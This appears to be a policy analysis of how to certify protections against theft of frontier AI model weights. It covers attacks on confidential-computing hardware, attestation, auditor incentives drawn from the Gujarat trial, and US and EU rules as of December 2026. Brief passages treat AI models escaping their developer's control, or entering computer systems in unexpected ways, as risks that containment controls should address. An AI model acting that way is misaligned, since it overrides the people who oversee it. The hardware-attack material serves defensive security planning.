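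There is less evidence about attacks on accelerators than on processors. NVIDIA shipped its first protected accelerator only in 2023, whereas researchers have been attacking SGX for about a decade. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examined the internals of NVIDIA's system and reported experiments to find weak points. Accelerator memory usually sits in the same package as the chip, so an attacker can't insert a device under it as they can with a server's memory modules. This makes the known attacks harder to repeat on accelerators but doesn't rule out others.

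### How good are the remedies?

*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because an attacker has to install the device in person. Guarding the machines is the most practical remedy today, and an evaluator can test it, for example by planting a harmless dummy device and seeing whether anyone finds it.

The risk of an insider attack depends on how many people can open the servers. Suppose 200 technicians can, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of working for an attacker. The chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent in a year and 45 per cent over a three-year facility certificate. If the provider requires two people for every opening, an attacker needs at least two of the 200, and the yearly chance falls to just under 2 per cent. That assumes the recruitments are independent, whereas an intelligence service would look for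 two people on the same shift.

On-site procedures also don't detect tampering that happened before delivery. Memory modules are spare parts that technicians replace all the time, and SecurityWeek reports that a Battering RAM device can stay inactive to avoid detection. Buying modules from the manufacturer and checking them on arrival reduces the risk. Apple, for example, photographs the components of its servers.

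Sealed racks, or chips that erase their keys when someone opens them, would protect against an attacker who gets past the guards. Banks have long kept their keys in such devices. But a key module handles a few kilobytes, while an AI server holds hundreds of gigabytes in use and needs regular repairs. Tamper protection for whole servers would also slow each repair, because somebody has to reload the keys and prove that the repaired machine has not been compromised.

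The earlier figure of 0.04 per cent for the combined risk with two roots of trust assumed that they fail independently. TEE.fail suggests that they may not, since one technique worked on both Intel and AMD. If one failure in five has a cause that affects both, the combined risk is about 0.43 per cent, roughly ten times higher. Using two vendors is still safer than using one, but the benefit is greatest when their designs differ, especially in how they encrypt memory.

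Moving a model from a hosting provider to the developer's own building removes the provider's staff as potential attackers. Suppliers and the developer's own employees remain, and those employees are more likely than the provider's staff to know what the weights are worth. The developer's building is also usually less well guarded than the provider's. The move makes the most sense when the developer fears the provider itself, or a government that could give the provider orders.

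Attestation is still worth keeping against attackers who are easier to stop. Its defenders can fairly say that it was never meant to protect against someone who can physically tamper with the hardware. With attestation, an administrator who wants the weights needs an unpatched flaw, a side channel or a colleague with physical access to the server. That is a large improvement against ordinary insiders and most hackers who get into the management software.

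The 2026 attacks weaken this argument but don't defeat it. Fabricked and the Milan attack were both software attacks, which the hardware was supposed to stop. Attestation is therefore a good control for a certificate at SL3 if an evaluator checks the firmware versions and the list of accepted chips. At SL4 and SL5, attestation can be only one layer, and the building's security has to protect the weights if it fails.

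### The December 2026 cryptography warning

All of these attacks leave the mathematics of the signatures alone. In December 2026 that became a question too.

On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report, said that AI companies had privately told the government about unknown weaknesses in current encryption. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that confirmed the main facts:

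- Researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models.
- The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.
- They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.
- They aren't an immediate threat to the public.

Neither the companies nor the government has named the algorithms, and the companies are not publishing their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures used for attestation. The question is reasonable because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chips in current use mostly sign their reports with elliptic-curve signatures, an older public-key method that the new standards are meant to replace. The Wall Street Journal's experts mention elliptic curves because quantum computers threaten them, and no official has said that the AI companies' discovery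 concerns elliptic curves.

If attestation signatures failed, the effect would be worse than that of TEE.fail. An attacker could forge a report without owning a chip, and a list of accepted processors would not help, because the attacker could forge the signature of any processor on it.

The key service encrypts the weights' key before sending it to the protected machine. If the key exchange has a weakness, someone could record that message now and decrypt it years later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA as saying that adversaries already collect encrypted data for this purpose. Old weights lose value as better models appear, so this threat matters less for weights than for customers' data.

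Hardware is the slow part of the move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA warned that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", as quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency told operators, among other things, to put quantum-resistant requirements into purchase contracts and plan to replace hardware where necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI say they will finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The statement doesn't specify whether that includes the roots of trust in machines they rent, which depend on chip makers and cloud providers.

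Other findings by Anthropic are easy to confuse with this one. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the cipher Intel uses to encrypt memory. Anthropic said neither affected any system in use. On 30 November it published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. According to MeriTalk, experts say the attack falls far short of breaking either standard, and the joint statement calls it unrelated to the weaknesses reported to the government. The attack is still a good reason to buy hardware that can switch algorithms, since a buyer can't be sure which one will last.

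### How a certificate should state the assumptions

A certificate for a hosted model should list, for each hardware assumption, the party that vouches for it and the event that would invalidate it.

| Assumption | What the certificate should say | Who vouches for it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No physical attacker | The chips don't protect against someone who opens the server. The certificate lists the sites, the accepted processors and the rules for opening a machine | The cloud provider, and the evaluator who tested the rules | An opening without a record, or a device nobody can explain |
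| Secret signing keys | The evaluator did not inspect how the chip maker guards its keys | The chip maker | A report of a leak from that type of chip |
| Sound signatures | The algorithm in use, and the date by which the hardware will change to a new one | The chip maker for the hardware, NIST for the standard | An official notice that the algorithm is weak |
| Current firmware | The minimum versions, and proof that the key service refuses older ones | The provider installs them and the developer enforces them | A published flaw in an accepted version |
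| No usable side channel | Which published attacks the evaluator tried on this processor, and what happened | The evaluator | A new attack on the same processor |
| Working revocation | How often the key service updates its list of revoked chips | The chip maker publishes the list and the developer applies it | A missed update |

The certifying body shouldn't wait for the chip maker to declare a flaw before it acts. Intel and AMD both treated TEE.fail as out of scope, so a developer that relied on their advisories would have had no patch to install and no reason to change anything. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that also fell outside AMD's threat model, but AMD issued fixes for it in December 2025. The certifying body has to read the research itself and decide whether it affects certified deployments.

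A provider's assurance that its building is secure is worthless if the provider is one of the attackers. If the threat model covers only corrupt technicians, the provider can reasonably give that assurance and the evaluator can check it. If the threat model also includes the provider, perhaps acting under orders from its government, nobody independent controls the building, and current commercial chips can't make up for that. The certificate should then say that it doesn't cover attacks by the provider, so that developers worried about them can keep their weights elsewhere.

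## Who should certify, and with what powers?

A certifying body that learns of a new attack on a certified deployment needs the power to make the developer respond. In December 2026, no US law set a minimum standard for protecting model weights, and existing rules mostly concerned what models do. The European Union had gone further, but its law leaves the required level of protection vague.

### Four ways to run a scheme

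Mitch and colleagues, the RAND team that proposed the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compare four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who would run it | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A regulator in the US Department of Commerce, under a new law | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | FedRAMP, under government purchasing rules | Medium | Medium | Medium |
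| Industry-led certification | A consortium of developers | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Nobody certifies, but the government offers help | Low | Low | None |

The regulator in the first arrangement would have the most power. It could inspect sites, arrange for government hackers to test a developer's systems, and impose fines. In one example, a critical violation costs $10 million plus $5 million for every day it continues, up to a total of about 2 per cent of annual revenue. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would reach that limit of $400 million after 78 days, and from then on only a suspension would add pressure.

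The second arrangement needs no new law. To sell to the federal government, a developer would have to meet a security level that depends on the data its model handles, from SL1 to SL3 for personnel records up to SL5 for secret intelligence. In the third, a consortium of developers and security experts would write the standards, accredit auditors and publish a register of certified models. Government officials could attend but not vote, and the consortium could punish a member only by suspending its certificate and publicising the failure. In the fourth, the government would share intelligence about attackers and open its penetration-testing and staff-vetting programmes to developers.

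The security ratings reflect both how strong the protection is and how many developers it covers. Authorisation for federal use is rated only medium, although its top tier requires SL5 and the government-enforced scheme aims for roughly SL3 and SL4. Federal authorisation is rated lower because developers can turn down federal work or apply only for a lower tier. For a buyer choosing a single deployment, it could therefore offer more protection than the government-enforced scheme.

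### How older schemes failed

Mitch and colleagues based their ratings on case studies of US schemes, 17 interviews and published literature. They could not determine which scheme gives the best security, because there is little public data on how well organisations under each scheme resist attack. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies. The case studies are more useful as a record of what goes wrong.

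Some schemes lacked the legal power to enforce their standards. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the electricity industry set up a body called NERC to write reliability standards. The standards were voluntary, and some companies didn't fully follow them. Congress didn't give NERC enforcement powers until 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. A consortium of AI developers would start with as little authority as NERC had in the 1960s.

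A regulator with legal powers can still let its rules go out of date, and it can lose those powers. The US Department of Homeland Security did not update its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants for more than ten years, and some plants found it no longer relevant. The law behind the department's programme for these plants expired in 2023, so the department can no longer enforce the programme.

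Other schemes had too few staff. HIPAA, the US law on health data, covers more than a million organisations. The number of federal investigators enforcing it fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose. Delays at FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for US federal agencies, led some agencies to use services that had no authorisation. Frontier AI has far fewer organisations to oversee. With 60 inspectors, a certifier could assign ten to each of six large developers, though it would be hard to find 60 people with the right skills.

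Self-assessment has done badly when officials checked it. HIPAA's enforcers relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves for years, then audited a sample and found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The US Department of Defense let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some did not use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many contractors now need an independent assessment. Outside checks can also be poor. In the payment card industry, some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

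### Who chooses and pays the evaluator?

An outside evaluator has a reason to be lenient if the company it examines chooses it, pays it and can replace it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

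Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year, who measured emissions in three seasons and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. A plant that filed no audit risked closure. Yet auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. This was often less than the measurements cost to take, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all.

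The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half kept the old system. For the others, Duflo and colleagues changed four things at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technicians returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
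- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were when compared with the repeats.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports across the two. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. Average emissions from plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

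According to Duflo and colleagues' summary of the trial, auditors' old reports showed 7 per cent of plants exceeding the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59 per cent.

The four changes could carry over to frontier AI, with some difficulties.

| Change in Gujarat | Equivalent for a frontier deployment | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The certifying body assigns an evaluator from an approved list | Few teams are qualified, and some will have worked for the developer |
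| Fixed fee from a pool | Developers pay a levy, and the certifying body pays the evaluator | The fee must be high enough for a thorough examination |
| Surprise repeat measurements | A second team repeats a random fifth of the checks | This suits settings and bandwidth tests better than judgements about staff |
| Pay linked to accuracy | An evaluator whose results don't hold up earns less or loses work | The second team may miss the same flaw |

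The pool could be small. At the January 2026 estimate of about $1 million or more for a moderate-assurance audit, auditing six developers once a year would cost about $6 million or more.

Repeat checks work because an evaluator can't predict which results the second team will test. Suppose an evaluator wrongly passes ten of the 262 controls in RAND's level 3 set, and a second team repeats 52 of them at random. The second team then has about a 90 per cent chance of repeating at least one of the ten. It might still make the same mistake as the first evaluator, as the repeated failures of chip evaluators show.

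Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. They introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show which one mattered most, though they have non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Pollution is also easier to check than security, since a technician can measure the same chimney again two weeks later. There is no similar way to check a claim that nobody has bribed a technician.

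Frontier evaluators have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, though its size is unknown. Unlike the auditors, some are non-profits that don't compete on price, and their reputations matter to them. But an evaluator with six possible clients has more to lose from offending one than an auditor with hundreds, and even a donor-funded evaluator needs the developer's permission to get access.

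The trial also shows why evaluators need the backing of a regulator that can impose penalties. The worst polluters probably improved most because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Without the threat of punishment, accurate reports might have changed very little.

### What the rules covered in December 2026

A developer could comply with most of the rules in force in December 2026 without any outsider checking whether a thief could copy its weights.

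| Rule or proposal | Status | Who checks | Does it cover theft of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, but participation is voluntary | A group of agencies including the NSA | No, it concerns models' ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and a board committee | No, it concerns how models behave |
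| California's SB 53 | Law | State officials, using what developers publish and report | Yes, but the developer chooses its own protections |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Law | Outside auditors | Only if the safety plan they audit covers it |
| EU AI Act | Law, with Commission enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models from August 2026 | The European Commission | Yes, it requires "adequate" protection |
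| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Private organisations that the government licenses | Possibly, as part of a company's general practices |
| Anthropic's proposal | Private draft of a bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Theft alone is not a ground for blocking a model |

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), includes protecting American intellectual property from theft among its aims, but its section on frontier models sets no security requirements for developers. That section's only protections against theft apply to the access that developers give the government for the classified cyber review. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This limits what agencies can do under the order, but Congress could still create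 a licence by law.

Security agencies lead the main federal review of frontier models, and NIST has only a consultative role (National Law Review, 2026), even though it writes most US security standards.

The government finished the details of the review by early August but didn't publish them. According to a September CBS News report, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

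On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page AI Responsibility Accord. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), lists four layers: internal controls on models, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee both.

According to CNA (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have the board committee meet by the January date. The controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a form of containment and therefore a security matter. The controls don't address theft, so an auditor could approve a developer whose weights any administrator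 could copy. Each company also hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns and note that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. An industry-led certification consortium could face the same kind of lawsuit.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer probably wouldn't have to report a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

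*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state can check their claims. Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. The report credits the law with inspiring similar ones in New York and Illinois, and Crowell & Moring note that Illinois also requires safety audits.

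In October 2026 California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. In its 2025 form, the California bill SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct. Neither version specified how well a developer must protect its model weights.

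Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

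These are the strongest powers in the table, and the only ones that clearly cover the building. But the Act describes the Commission's evaluations mainly in terms of access to the model and its source code, from which it would learn little about locks, guards or technicians. The code of practice lets developers choose their own security goals, so the Commission has no fixed security level to enforce.

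Several bills were pending or planned in Congress in mid-September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The FRONTIER Act would create a senior Commerce Department post with the power to license private organisations to assess AI companies, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. The planned Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also planned a bill to ban "superintelligence".

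Another proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, includes independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, so it is probably the closest of these bills to security certification (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

### The dispute over government vetting

Sexton wants mandatory vetting before release, because the government already requires it for cars, medicines and nuclear technology, and a developer can leave a voluntary scheme. He suggests two possible vetting bodies. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing group. It could use classified information more easily than a private firm, but it might be slow and open to political pressure. He thinks its budget, now $15 million, should be at least $100 million a year. The other is a private organisation of the kind the FRONTIER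 Act would license. He warns that these could become rubber stamps because the developers would pay them.

He also points out that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Great American AI Act requires anyone to decide, before release, whether a model should be blocked. This gap matters less for preventing theft, because blocking a release doesn't protect weights that already exist. To protect them, a vetting law would need separate requirements that apply from the start of training.

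Dean Ball, a former White House official who helped write the administration's AI strategy, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) that the supposedly voluntary US review had become mandatory licensing in practice, and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He cited the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was reportedly at the government's request.

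Ball has since joined OpenAI, though he says the essay doesn't represent the company's views. He accepts that the risks are serious and wants clear rules. He argues that frontier models earn back much of their cost in the few months after release, so every week of delay is expensive. If a model leads its rivals for about seven weeks, a 30-day wait would use up about 60 per cent of that time.

De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable and objects mainly to the secrecy. The US government has long published the encryption strength or processor speed that triggers an export review, while keeping its own test methods secret. She would treat frontier models the same way. She also wants written reasons, a right of appeal, yearly statistics and a fixed time limit, after which the release goes ahead unless the government invokes a specific legal power. When she wrote in August,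 about 100 organisations had early access to the newest models, and nobody had published how the government chose those organisations.

Most of this would be easy to apply to security certification, because RAND's level 3 controls and the SL5 draft are already public. Only the intelligence about particular attackers needs to be secret. De Mooy's time limit is also less risky for theft than for other dangers, as long as the security requirements still apply and the release creates no new copies of the weights.

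Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a federal bill drafted by Anthropic. Outside evaluators would regularly review the largest developers and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Only the Commerce Department could block a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge. It could do so only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion. The disaster would have to result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

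Requiring the department to persuade a judge would protect developers from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic has a strong interest in that because the June directive shut down its most advanced models for 19 days. But the high threshold would make the law weak against theft. If an evaluator found that any technician could copy the weights, the department would have to persuade a judge that the theft would soon lead to a disaster. The bill would also override some state laws, which would leave developers with fewer separate rules but might remove some of the stricter ones.

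In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of the assessment firm Schellman criticises the White House Accord for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments or what independence means. A firm could, for example, help design a developer's controls and then assess them. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business relationships and independent reviews of their work. Schellman sells such assessments, so stricter requirements for assessors would probably bring it business.

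Her criticism of the Accord is sound, but her remedies would still let developers choose and pay their assessors. Gujarat's auditors also had to hold formal qualifications and renew their certification, but they often filed false reports. Her call for independent quality reviews is closer to what worked there, especially if the reviewers repeat the tests themselves.

### Separating the powers

Only government could plausibly compel a developer, but it makes an awkward evaluator. It buys AI models, it may be in a dispute with a developer, and some developers may see it as a possible attacker. Sexton questions whether the Fable 5 order reflected the breakdown of Anthropic's relationship with the Department of War. An official who can both suspend a model and decide whether it passes could easily disguise a political decision as a technical one.

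A better arrangement would give these jobs to different bodies. NIST could write the public standard, with advice from the intelligence agencies on what attackers can do. A certifying body independent of the developers and the White House could assign licensed evaluators, pay them from a levy and have a second team repeat some of their tests. A regulator could then enforce the certifying body's decisions through fines and suspensions, subject to appeal in court. This arrangement is closest to the first of RAND's four and would require an act of Congress.

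Security requirements could come sooner through federal purchasing. The bar on licensing in Executive Order 14409 doesn't appear to prevent agencies from setting security conditions in their contracts, since a developer can decline the work. The conditions would have to cover every copy of the weights, including those on the developer's research network.
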